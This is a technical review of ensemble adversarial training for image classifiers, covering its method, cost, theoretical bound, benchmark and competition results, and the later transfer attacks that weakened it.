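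Training ran on 50 machines in parallel, with batches of 16 images. The optimiser was RMSProp, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The learning rate started at 0.045, and the researchers multiplied it by 0.94 every two epochs, as Kurakin and colleagues had done.

For testing, they set aside Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. None of these models supplied training examples, but each closely resembles some of the fixed models, so the tests measure transfer to new models from familiar architecture families.

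On MNIST, they trained each of their four architectures twice, for 12 epochs each time. One run used a single fixed model of the same architecture, and the other used three fixed models of different architectures.

### Diversity of examples

Tramèr and colleagues also expected diverse source models to help. Models with different architectures and parameters perturb the same image differently, so training covers more of the ways an attacker might change it. A single fixed model always gives an image the same perturbation at a given ε, and the network might learn to recognise that perturbation. If the source model is instead chosen at random for each batch, an image will probably appear with different perturbations in different epochs.

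Decoupling and diversity can occur separately. Training on adversarial examples from one fixed model provides decoupling but little diversity. Input dropout and a random step before the gradient is computed make the perturbations more varied, but the attack still uses the gradients of the network being trained, and training can make those gradients a poor guide to effective perturbations.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that decoupling provided the main benefit. Adding a third fixed model when training Inception v3 improved robustness to transferred examples only slightly, and it made the network much more vulnerable to single-step attacks that used its own gradients. But the third model also cut the share of adversarial examples made with the network's own gradients from a third to a quarter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. On MNIST, one fixed model usually worked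 well, and three sometimes worked better.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) studied classifiers that detect artificially generated or manipulated media. Training them on adversarial examples from several attacks and several source models made them more robust, but unevenly. Using diverse source models reduced overfitting to one model's weaknesses, but could not fully compensate for differences between the training and test data. The researchers also suspected that some detectors had overfitted to artefacts of the adversarial examples used in training, which made them less accurate on other perturbations.

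### Cost of the fixed models

A fixed model's gradient for a given image never changes, so a developer can compute these gradients once, before training starts, and store them. A single-step attack requires only the sign of each coordinate, and the same signs work for any ε. Random crops or colour changes during training alter the image, so they would require new gradients.

With n − 1 fixed models and the current network, there are n sources. If the developer has stored the fixed models' gradients, only one batch in n, on average, needs a fresh attack. To estimate the saving, count one forward and backward pass over a full batch as one unit. The update costs one unit, and a single-step attack on half of the batch costs about half a unit. Ordinary single-step adversarial training then costs 1.5 units per batch, and ensemble adversarial training costs

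$$1 + \frac{0.5}{n}$$

This is 1.17 units with two fixed models and 1.125 with three, reductions of 22% and 25%. Computing the stored gradients adds only one pass over the training set for each fixed model. By the same count, seven-step PGD on every image would take eight units per batch.

Ensemble adversarial training needs less computation per batch, but not necessarily less over the whole training run. Kurakin and colleagues trained their Inception v3 for 187 epochs, but the ensemble-trained versions needed 280, about 50% more. Multiplying epochs by units gives about 280 for ordinary adversarial training, compared with 327 for two fixed models and 315 for three. Even with stored gradients, ensemble adversarial training would have needed 12% to 16% more computation.

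In practice, Tramèr and colleagues did not store the gradients, so every batch needed a fresh attack. This brings the estimate to 420, 50% more than ordinary adversarial training. They also had to keep all the models in memory, so they reduced the batch size from 32 to 16. They attribute the slower convergence to the smaller batches and the harder adversarial examples. Storing the gradients would have made the smaller batches unnecessary, so the estimates of 327 and 315 may be too high. The delay was much shorter for Inception ResNet v2, which took 175 epochs compared with about 160 for a baseline model.

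### The domain-adaptation bound

Tramèr and colleagues support the method with a result from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on data from one distribution and applied to data from another. They treat each attacker as a distribution, sampled by picking a labelled image at random, perturbing it with an attack on some model, and keeping the correct label. The fixed models define the training attackers A₁, …, A_k, and A* is an unknown attacker whose images the network receives after training.

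Their informal version of the result is that a network robust to the training attackers has bounded error against A*, as long as A* is not "much stronger" on average. For the formal version, they assume that the network trains only on N examples from the fixed models, divided equally among them. Let H be the class of models that training could produce. Then, with probability at least 1 − p over the choice of training examples,

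$$\sup_{h\in H}\big|\hat{R}(h,A_{\text{train}})-R(h,A^*)\big| \;\le\; \operatorname{disc}_H(A_{\text{train}},A^*) + 2R_N(H) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

On the left, R̂ is the network's average loss on its training examples, and R is its expected loss on examples from the future attacker. The bound limits the difference between them for every model in H at once, including the one that training selects. If the right-hand side is small, a low training loss implies a low loss against A*.

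The discrepancy, disc, measures how much the future attacker differs from the training attackers:

$$\operatorname{disc}_H = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\Big|\Pr_{A_i}\big[h_1(x^{\text{adv}})=h_2(x^{\text{adv}})\big]-\Pr_{A^*}\big[h_1(x^{\text{adv}})=h_2(x^{\text{adv}})\big]\Big|$$

For each training attacker, the formula uses the largest change in how often two models in H agree between that attacker's examples and those of the future attacker, A*. Suppose there is one training attacker, and two models give the same answer on 90% of its examples but on only 50% of the future attacker's. The discrepancy is then at least 0.4. If a network misclassifies 10% of its training examples, the bound on its error against the future attacker is at least 50%, even before the other two terms are added.

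R_N(H) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in H can fit random labels. A class that can fit almost anything may do well on the training examples by chance. The complexity tends to zero as N grows, but it can be large when the class is flexible and N is small.

The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample. *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and Ye, 2013) gives the general theorem behind this bound, with explicit constants. For errors counted as 0 or 1 and equal numbers of examples from each source, the term is √(ln(1/p)/2N). With a million examples and p = 0.05, it is about 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points of error, so sampling error is a minor concern on a dataset the size of ImageNet.

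More data cannot remove the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the difference between training loss and future loss converges only to within the distance between the two distributions.

The bound also gives no general advantage to diversity. It averages the training attackers' discrepancies from the future attacker, so a varied set of fixed models helps only if it lowers that average. If one fixed model has a discrepancy of 0.1, adding another with 0.5 raises the average to 0.3. Adding models without adding examples does not reduce the bound's other terms either.

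### Limits of the guarantee

The phrase "not much stronger" loosely describes the discrepancy, which measures difference in either direction. Tramèr and colleagues explain the condition in terms of rankings: if the training attackers cause more errors in one model than in another, the future attacker should too. This is plausible for a Step-LL attack on another Inception network, but less plausible for rotations, since a network can resist ℓ∞ noise and still fail on rotated images. The theorem formally covers an attacker who uses rotations because it does not limit the type of perturbation, but the discrepancy could be so large that the bound has no practical value.

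The theorem as stated also leaves out a condition. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between distributions of labelled data, and show that this distance is at most the discrepancy plus a term for differences in how the two distributions assign labels. The bound for ensemble adversarial training contains only the discrepancy. The missing term is zero if a single rule gives the correct label for every perturbed image, which is a reasonable assumption when ε is too small to change what the image shows. The derivation also treats that rule as a member of H, which in effect assumes that some network in the class classifies every adversarial example correctly.

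A defender cannot calculate the discrepancy for an unknown attacker, because the formula requires examples from that attacker. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the bound of Zhang and colleagues as "quite uninformative in practice" when labels for the target data are unavailable. With adversarial examples, the defender knows the correct label of each original image but lacks the attacker's perturbed versions.

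Examples from the future attacker A* would not solve the problem for a flexible class of networks H. H could contain two networks that give the same answers except on images with a pattern typical of A*, where one of them changes its answer to another class. The two would agree on all the training attackers' examples and on none of A*'s, so the discrepancy would be 1 and the bound would allow any error rate, even if the network that training selects is robust.

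The theorem does not cover attackers who use the network's own gradients. It requires A* to be a single distribution that does not depend on the network that training selects. A white-box attacker computes perturbations for the finished network, so each possible network would face a different distribution. The theorem excludes attackers who query the network and adapt to its answers for the same reason. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that R+FGSM, a white-box attack, still defeats ensemble adversarial training.

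The same difficulty affects the training procedure. Tramèr and colleagues leave clean images and adversarial examples from the current network out of the proof and state that the result extends easily to both. Clean images pose no problem because they come from another fixed distribution. But examples from the current network change with every update, so covering them would require a different argument.

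The theorem does apply to transfer attackers, who by Tramèr and colleagues' definition know the network's architecture, its training procedure and the architectures of the fixed models. They lack only the final parameters and the random numbers used in training. Such an attacker could repeat the training and craft adversarial examples against the resulting copy. The fixed models in the ImageNet experiments had no adversarial training, so examples from a defended copy might differ considerably from those used in training. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, a defended copy produced far more damaging examples than an undefended one. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether ensemble-trained networks resist this kind of attack.

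### Difference from ensembles that vote

"Ensemble defence" can also mean a group of models that classify each input together. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, define three ways to combine the models' answers. Under unanimity, the group rejects the input unless all the models agree. Under majority voting, more than half must agree. Under averaging, the group adds up the models' class scores and chooses the class with the highest total. An attacker must defeat the combined decision with a single perturbation, which is harder if the models have different weaknesses. On MNIST, Jonas and Evans could prove robustness for 72.7% of test images with one network and for 85.6% with ten networks combined by averaging, each trained to resist different class changes.

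Ensemble adversarial training produces a single network and doesn't use the fixed models after training, so classifying an image takes a fifth of the computation needed for a vote among five similar networks. During training, adversarial examples must transfer from the fixed models to the network, or they would be too weak to be useful for training. But in a voting ensemble, transfer between members helps the attacker, because an example that fools one member is then likely to fool the others.

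Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained ensembles of five networks with a penalty for gradients that point in similar directions. They then combined this with ensemble adversarial training, using a single fixed model to supply the adversarial examples. The combination can work better than either method alone. In one test on CIFAR-10, with transferred FGSM examples at ε = 0.03, accuracy was 45.3% with the gradient penalty alone, 64.6% with ensemble adversarial training alone and 68.5% with both.

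Ensemble adversarial training is easy to confuse with defences that combine several models. Jonas and Evans list the method of Tramèr and colleagues among ensemble defences, although they correctly say its purpose is to diversify the examples for one model. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) cites the method under adversarial training and discusses groups of dissimilar models separately. *Learning from Peers* (2025) uses "ensemble adversarial training" for methods that make the members of a group more diverse or reduce transfer between them. A robustness figure published under that name may therefore describe several networks working together, which would make it a poor comparison for a single network trained with fixed models.

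## What ensemble adversarial training achieved in its first tests

The theorem behind ensemble adversarial training limits a network's error only against attacks similar to those used in training, and a developer cannot measure in advance how similar an attack will be. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tested their networks on adversarial examples from models they had not used to generate training examples. These transfer attacks added about half as many errors as they did to networks given ordinary single-step adversarial training. Attackers who could compute several gradients of the network itself could still fool it.

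### Transfer attacks on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues ran five attacks (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, and PGD) on each of the three models they had set aside for testing. They also ran the attacks on all three models at once, because an example that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They tested the resulting 20 attacks on 10,000 images with ε = 16/256.

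For each network, they reported the highest of the 20 error rates, which is the error when the attacker uses the best single attack on every image. An attacker who could try several attacks on each image might do better. If two attacks each caused errors on a different 30% of the images, the highest error rate would be 30%, but an attacker who tried both would cause errors on 60%.

| Network | Adversarial training | Error on clean images | Error on Step-LL, own gradients | Highest error on transfer attacks |
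|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

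The networks would have made many of these errors without any attack. The worst transfer attack raised Inception v3's error above its level on clean images by 18.8 percentage points with ordinary adversarial training, 10.4 with ensemble adversarial training using two fixed models, and 9.2 with three. For Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training reduced this increase from 14.7 points to 6.8.

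FGSM examples transferred best, while R+Step-LL and the iterative attacks were less effective. Attacking the three source models together worked no better than attacking them individually. The last column therefore mostly measures resistance to single-step attacks, the same kind the networks trained on. Some multi-step attacks published after 2017 transfer well and would be a harder test.

Tramèr and colleagues found little change with smaller values of ε or other source models. They also reported that the Inception v3 trained with two fixed models was not vulnerable to examples from the one trained with three, though they gave no figure. This result is relevant to an attacker who trains a defended copy of the network.

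### The cost of a third fixed model

Ensemble adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. For Inception v3, clean error rose from 22.0% to 23.6% with two fixed models and 24.2% with three. Error on Step-LL examples from the network's own gradients rose more, from 26.6% to 30.0% and 43.3% respectively. Tramèr and colleagues say error on these examples rose because only a third or a quarter of the adversarial examples used in training came from the network's own gradients.

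The first two fixed models lowered the worst transfer error by 6.8 percentage points, but the third lowered it by only 0.6 more. With 10,000 test images, each error rate has a sampling error of about ±0.9 points, so the gain from the third model could be due to chance.

The view that decoupling matters more than diversity is based on this small gain, but the share of examples from the network's own gradients changed at the same time. A cleaner experiment would have kept that share at a third and divided the rest among either two or three fixed models. Going from no fixed models to two does not separate the two effects either, because the two models had different architectures and so added both decoupling and diversity.

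### White-box attacks and gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues measured gradient masking as before, by the Step-LL loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss:

| Adversarial training | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 17% |
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Ensemble, two fixed models | 13% | 14% |
| Ensemble, three fixed models | 18% | – |

With three fixed models, Step-LL was almost as close to the iterative attack as it was on the undefended Inception v3. This suggests that a stronger attack was another reason for the 43.3% error on the network's own Step-LL examples. The network with ordinary adversarial training had only 26.6% error on this test, but some of that apparent robustness came from a weaker attack.

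Against the ensemble-trained networks, the two-step attack was stronger than R+Step-LL, so a first step along the gradient at the image was again more useful to the attacker than a random one. The reverse had been true for the Inception v3 with ordinary adversarial training.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a 2017 contest, says that training on examples from several models can largely overcome gradient masking. The measurements support this for the network trained with three fixed models. But less masking does not by itself make a network robust, and more informative gradients also help a white-box attacker.

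Tramèr and colleagues state that ensemble adversarial training did not protect against iterative Step-LL or R+Step-LL computed on the network itself. They omitted the error rates because they were similar to those after ordinary adversarial training, which on Inception v3 were 64.8% for R+Step-LL and 98.5% for the 20-step attack. The ensemble-trained networks had therefore moved away from the degenerate minimum but had not reached the robust one.

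### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr and colleagues also included the Inception v3 trained with two fixed models in their search for mutually perpendicular perturbations that change a network's prediction. The most promising candidates follow the gradient closely, but the more perpendicular perturbations there are, the less closely they can all follow it.

Let v contain the sign of the gradient, +1 or −1, for each of d coordinates. Let r₁, …, r_k be perpendicular vectors that also consist of +1s and −1s, and suppose that the product v·rᵢ is at least αd for each of them. A value of α = 1 would mean perfect agreement with the gradient's signs, and α = 0 would mean agreement on only half the coordinates. The squared length of v is d, and its components along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than that:

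$$d=\|v\|_2^2\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(v\cdot r_i)^2}{d}\;\ge\;k\alpha^2 d,\qquad\text{so}\quad \alpha\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Regular Hadamard matrices reach this limit. These are square tables of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows that all have the same sum. For an image with four coordinates and a gradient that is positive in all of them, one such matrix gives the directions (−, +, +, +), (+, −, +, +), (+, +, −, +) and (+, +, +, −). Each has the same sign as the gradient in three of the four coordinates, so α = 1/2. With 100 directions, α is 0.1 and each direction matches the gradient's sign in only 55% of the coordinates. If the loss were linear, a perturbation in one of these directions would raise it, on average, only a tenth as much as FGSM. A network that misclassifies the image under all 100 perturbations is therefore vulnerable even to perturbations that are only weakly aligned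 with its gradient.

For the undefended Inception v3, the search found more than 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the images. After ordinary adversarial training, it found either none or at least 90 for most images. After ensemble adversarial training with two fixed models, only a small fraction of images had many adversarial directions, which Tramèr and colleagues took as evidence that the network was more robust.

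A low count can result from gradient masking as well as from robustness, because the search follows the gradient. Masking did lower the count after ordinary adversarial training. The network trained with two fixed models had less masking, but its Step-LL share was 13%, still below the undefended network's 19%. Some of the improvement in its count may therefore be due to the remaining masking.

### Mixed results on MNIST

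On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues tested four architectures, labelled A to D. A, B and C are convolutional, and B also has an input dropout layer. D is fully connected. They trained new copies of all four as sources and ran FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD on each, which gave 12 transfer attacks. The budget was ε = 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. (The caption of their results table gives 16, apparently by mistake.) The table shows the highest error over the 12 attacks, with the average in brackets:

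| Architecture | Ordinary adversarial training | One fixed model, same architecture | Three fixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8% (7.7%) | 6.6% (5.2%) | 6.5% (4.3%) |
| B | 8.9% (5.5%) | 6.8% (5.3%) | 8.8% (5.1%) |
| C | 29.3% (18.7%) | 17.2% (10.7%) | 14.5% (8.4%) |
| D | 32.5% (23.5%) | 38.6% (28.0%) | 29.8% (15.6%) |

Architectures A and C improved with either number of fixed models. They also had the most severe masking, with ordinary adversarial training reducing the FGSM loss to 0% of the iterative attack's loss. One fixed model of the same architecture adds little diversity, so the improvement in A and C is better evidence for decoupling than the ImageNet comparison is.

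Network D, by contrast, stayed close to linear during ordinary adversarial training, so there was less masking for decoupling to remove. Training with one fixed model raised its worst error from 32.5% to 38.6% and its average error from 23.5% to 28.0%. Using three fixed models of different architectures reduced the average to 15.6%, a much larger gain than the third model brought on ImageNet. For a network like D, the variety of the examples may matter more than whether the network can influence them.

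Model B had little to gain because input dropout had already limited the gradient masking. Training on adversarial examples from one fixed model lowered its worst error by about two percentage points, but using three fixed models left it almost unchanged.

MNIST also has unusually few grey pixels, which makes ℓ∞ robustness easier to achieve. In an average image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes most perturbations of up to 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding to a network without adversarial training, and its error under a white-box iterative attack was at most 11.4%. No similarly simple method is known for ImageNet, so the MNIST results may not carry over to larger images.

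### First round of the NIPS 2017 competition

All these tests used attacks that the designers of the defence had chosen. A competition for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, tested defences against attacks from independent teams. Google Brain organised it, and two of the organisers, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had also worked on ensemble adversarial training. Competitors submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. An attack program could not query the defences, and its changes to the images were limited to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness steps, with the limit set for each batch of 100 images.

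The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions in the first development round, with an accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 89.9% for the second-placed defence. Its score was only 2.6 percentage points below its 97.9% accuracy on clean images.

The images were much easier than ImageNet's usual test images, on which the same network had an accuracy of 79.8%. Tramèr and colleagues describe the easier images as an intentionally easy subset of ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues instead say that they collected new images, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Most of the budgets were also smaller than the 16 steps in the earlier ImageNet tests, so the 95.3% is not comparable with the 73.0% accuracy the network kept there.

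### The final round and two ways of scoring

After the first round, the designers released the network publicly. Many teams built defences on it, and attackers could now compute its gradients. The organisers also kept it in the competition as a baseline. The final used 5,000 secret images and attracted 107 defences and 156 attacks. These are some of the results from the report of Kurakin and colleagues:

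| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy against any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising before four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding before the released network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Median filtering before several adversarially trained networks | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Random perturbation before the released network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The released network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

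The released network fell from first place to 56th, and one attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%, or 93 of the 5,000 images. Tramèr and colleagues report the first-round victory but not this result.

The organisers ranked defences by average accuracy. For a defence d, a set of attacks A and N images Iₖ with correct labels yₖ, the score was

$$\text{average}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

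The square brackets count 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After the competition, they also calculated a worst-case score, which keeps only the attack that did the most damage:

$$\text{worst}(d)=\frac{1}{N}\min_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

The organisers excluded attacks that failed to process every image, and the published totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the defence scores. A defence could match the winner's average of 95.3% with 96% accuracy against 144 of these attacks and 0% against the other. Weak attacks also raise the average. Of the 156 attacks submitted, 65 were targeted, meaning they tried to produce a specific wrong answer, and Kurakin and colleagues found these much weaker than attacks that accept any wrong answer.

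An attacker who knows which attack works best will use it, so the worst-case score is more relevant to security. But it still covers only the submitted attacks, and the defences were not equally exposed, because attackers had the released network's parameters while competitors kept their own additions secret.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe how the winning attack used this access. It took ten steps, combining the current gradient with those from earlier steps, and attacked eight networks at once. Three of the eight were ensemble-trained, including the released Inception ResNet v2. The final was therefore partly a white-box test for that network, and its result is consistent with the white-box weakness its designers had already reported.

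### What protected the defences built on the network

Tramèr and colleagues say that defences using ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case, and contrast the winner's 11.8% with the 53.6% of Rafael Moraes's defence, which randomly perturbed each image before passing it to their released network. But Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) report in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that the winning defence averaged the class scores of four networks, two of which were ensemble-trained, so the comparison does not separate defences with ensemble adversarial training from those without it. The released network alone scored 1.9%, so the training alone could not have produced Moraes's result.

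In such a defence, random padding and ensemble adversarial training may protect against different attacks. Xie, Wang and colleagues tested the padding used in the second-placed defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017). The padding weakened iterative attacks, which the ensemble-trained network could not resist by itself. Even with only four possible padding patterns, iterative examples made for one pattern often failed on another, because they depended on the exact position of the image. Single-step examples transferred well between patterns but failed against the ensemble-trained network.

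Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose defence came fourth, tested whether adversarial training contributed to the protection. His account appears in the report by Kurakin and colleagues. He used a multi-step attack against nine networks at once and measured their errors with and without a median filter, which smooths the image by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window. The attack did not take the filter into account.

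| Network included in the attack | Error without filter | Error with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Inception v3, ordinary adversarial training | 100.0% | 40.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble, two fixed models | 99.4% | 58.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 95.0% | 39.4% |

The filter barely helped the undefended network but greatly reduced the errors of the others, so adversarial training contributed. But ensemble adversarial training had no clear advantage here. Among the Inception v3 networks, the one with ordinary adversarial training did best. The percentages are all multiples of 1/160, so the test set was probably small. An attack designed for the filter might also have given different results.

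In the same report, Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, describes an experiment relevant to attackers who train their own defended networks. He attacked seven networks together, including the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, and applied small random transformations to the image while computing the gradients. He then tested the adversarial examples on networks he had left out of the attack, using ImageNet images that the undefended Inception v3 classified correctly. With ε = 16/255, the examples fooled the Inception v3 trained with two fixed models 62.8% of the time and the one trained with three 58.1% of the time. The highest transfer errors in the original tests had been 34.0% and 33.4%. Huang's attack differed from those in the original tests in several ways, so the increase cannot be attributed to the defended source alone. But his results show that an attacker could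 fool ensemble-trained networks on most images without access to their parameters.

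## Later attacks on ensemble-trained models and later uses of transferred examples

In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, multi-step attacks transferred less well to ensemble-trained networks than single-step attacks did. Researchers soon designed multi-step attacks whose examples did transfer, and tested them on the three ImageNet networks from the original paper, which later papers call Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. The number after "ens" counts the network being trained as well as the fixed models, so Inc-v3ens3 had two fixed models. By 2019, an attacker with access only to undefended models could fool each of the three networks on more than three-quarters of the test images.

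### Momentum attacks

An iterative attack follows the source model's gradient closely, so it may end at a point where the loss is high only because of a peculiarity of that model. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which presents the attack that won the 2017 competition, compares this to overfitting. The attack adds up the gradients from all its steps so far instead of using only the latest one:

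$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how quickly earlier gradients lose influence. Setting μ = 0 gives the ordinary iterative attack, while μ = 1, which transferred best, weights the gradients from all steps equally. The attack takes T steps of size α = ε/T, so the total perturbation cannot exceed ε.

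Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1 in three successive steps. The ordinary iterative attack raises the pixel twice and then lowers it, a net rise of one step. The momentum attack with μ = 1 follows the running totals, which are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so it raises the pixel three times despite the brief reversal, which may be peculiar to the source model.

On Inception v3, successive perturbations did point in more similar directions with momentum. As the number of steps grew from 1 to 10, the ordinary attack's success on other models gradually fell, while the momentum attack's success stayed high. Steadier steps also make the perturbation larger in the ℓ2 norm, as in the example above, where the pixel moved by three steps instead of one. The paper mentions this extra size as a simpler possible explanation, since it may itself help the examples transfer.

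An attacker can also combine several source models by averaging their logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities. The researchers tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven models in the study classified correctly, with ε = 16/255. The table shows the percentage of images that each ensemble-trained network misclassified. The "six other models" are four undefended models and the two remaining ensemble-trained networks.

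| Attack | Source | Inception v3, two fixed models | Inception v3, three fixed models | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Undefended Inception ResNet v2 | 13.1% | 12.1% | 7.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | Undefended Inception ResNet v2 | 8.9% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| Momentum | Undefended Inception ResNet v2 | 26.1% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| FGSM | Six other models | 15.4% | 15.0% | 6.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | Six other models | 18.6% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
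| Momentum | Six other models | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |

In the original tests, the worst transfer attack caused errors on about 14%, 12% and 9%, respectively, of the images that each network had classified correctly. The momentum attack on six source models caused about three times as many errors. It used more source models than the original attack and included defended ones, so the table does not show which of these changes mattered more.

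The paper also tested an ℓ2 limit equal to the length of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by 16 brightness steps. It allows every perturbation that the ℓ∞ limit allows, and also larger changes to some pixels if the changes to others are smaller. Under this limit, the momentum attack succeeded on 59.8%, 66.5% and 56.4% of images.

### Translation-invariant attacks

In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) investigated why defended networks still resisted most transferred examples. They mapped the image regions that contributed most to each model's answer. Undefended models relied on similar regions, but defended models, including an ensemble-trained network, relied on different ones. A perturbation closely fitted to the source model's regions may therefore miss those the target relies on.

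Their attack looks for a single perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image:

$$\max_{\|x^{\text{adv}}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,L\big(\theta, T_{ij}(x^{\text{adv}}), y\big)$$

T_ij shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weights w_ij are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way, there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, which would mean computing 225 gradients for every step. Dong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted image almost as it does to the original. The gradients for all the copies are then about the same, and the sum becomes a weighted average of shifted versions of one gradient. In practice, the attack computes a single gradient and smooths it with a 15 × 15 table of weights W. For a single step, this gives

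$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where * stands for the smoothing. Suppose that three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3, −1 and 2, and the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The smoothed gradient for the middle pixel is 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the attack raises that pixel instead of lowering it. The perturbation loses fine detail, which is the part most likely to depend on one particular model.

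An attacker can add the smoothing to any gradient-based attack. Dong and colleagues combined it with momentum, and also with the diverse inputs method, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. The second-placed defence in the 2017 competition had used the same kind of transformation to protect a network. They computed examples on four undefended models together, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks, using 1,000 images from the competition:

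| Attack | Inception v3, two fixed models | Inception v3, three fixed models | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| FGSM with smoothing | 39.1% | 38.8% | 31.6% |
| Momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Momentum with smoothing | 76.4% | 74.4% | 69.6% |
| Diverse inputs | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Diverse inputs with smoothing | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

Smoothing helped the attack in every case, most of all against Inception ResNet v2, previously the most robust of the three networks. The attacker needed no queries and no defended copy of the target. Even with undefended Inception ResNet v2 as the only source, the strongest combination fooled the three networks on 61.3%, 60.1% and 59.5% of images. The defences that had come first and second in the competition did no better against the four-model attack, with error rates of 82.6% and 81.4%.

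The two studies used different images and different numbers of steps, so their success rates are not directly comparable and only the differences within each table are reliable. The momentum attack without smoothing succeeded more often in the later study than in the earlier one, even though the earlier study's source models included defended networks.

### Transfer from a model trained on PGD examples

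Attackers can also improve the source model instead of the attack method. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained an Inception v3 on clean images and multi-step adversarial examples of ImageNet images. They added a penalty for differences between the logits f of each clean image xᵢ and its adversarial version x̃ᵢ:

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|_2^2$$

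J is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch of m clean images and their adversarial versions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give both versions of an image the correct label, and the penalty also encourages similar scores for the two versions in every class.

Kannan and colleagues then used this network as the source for a transfer attack that takes several steps towards a random wrong class. The attack reduced the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. The 66.6% matches the original worst-case result for the network with three fixed models, whose clean accuracy was 75.8%. The worst transfer attack therefore added about 29 percentage points of error, up from about 9. An attack that accepted any wrong answer might have lowered accuracy further.

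They suspected that this attack was strong because its source had trained on multi-step examples, unlike any source in the original tests. Mądry and colleagues had found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

Kannan and colleagues also reported the white-box results that Tramèr and colleagues had left out. They ran eight targeted attacks, including versions of PGD, with up to ten steps and a budget of up to 16/255. The lowest accuracy was 1.3% for the ensemble-trained network, 1.5% for the network of Kurakin and colleagues, and 0.7% for an undefended one.

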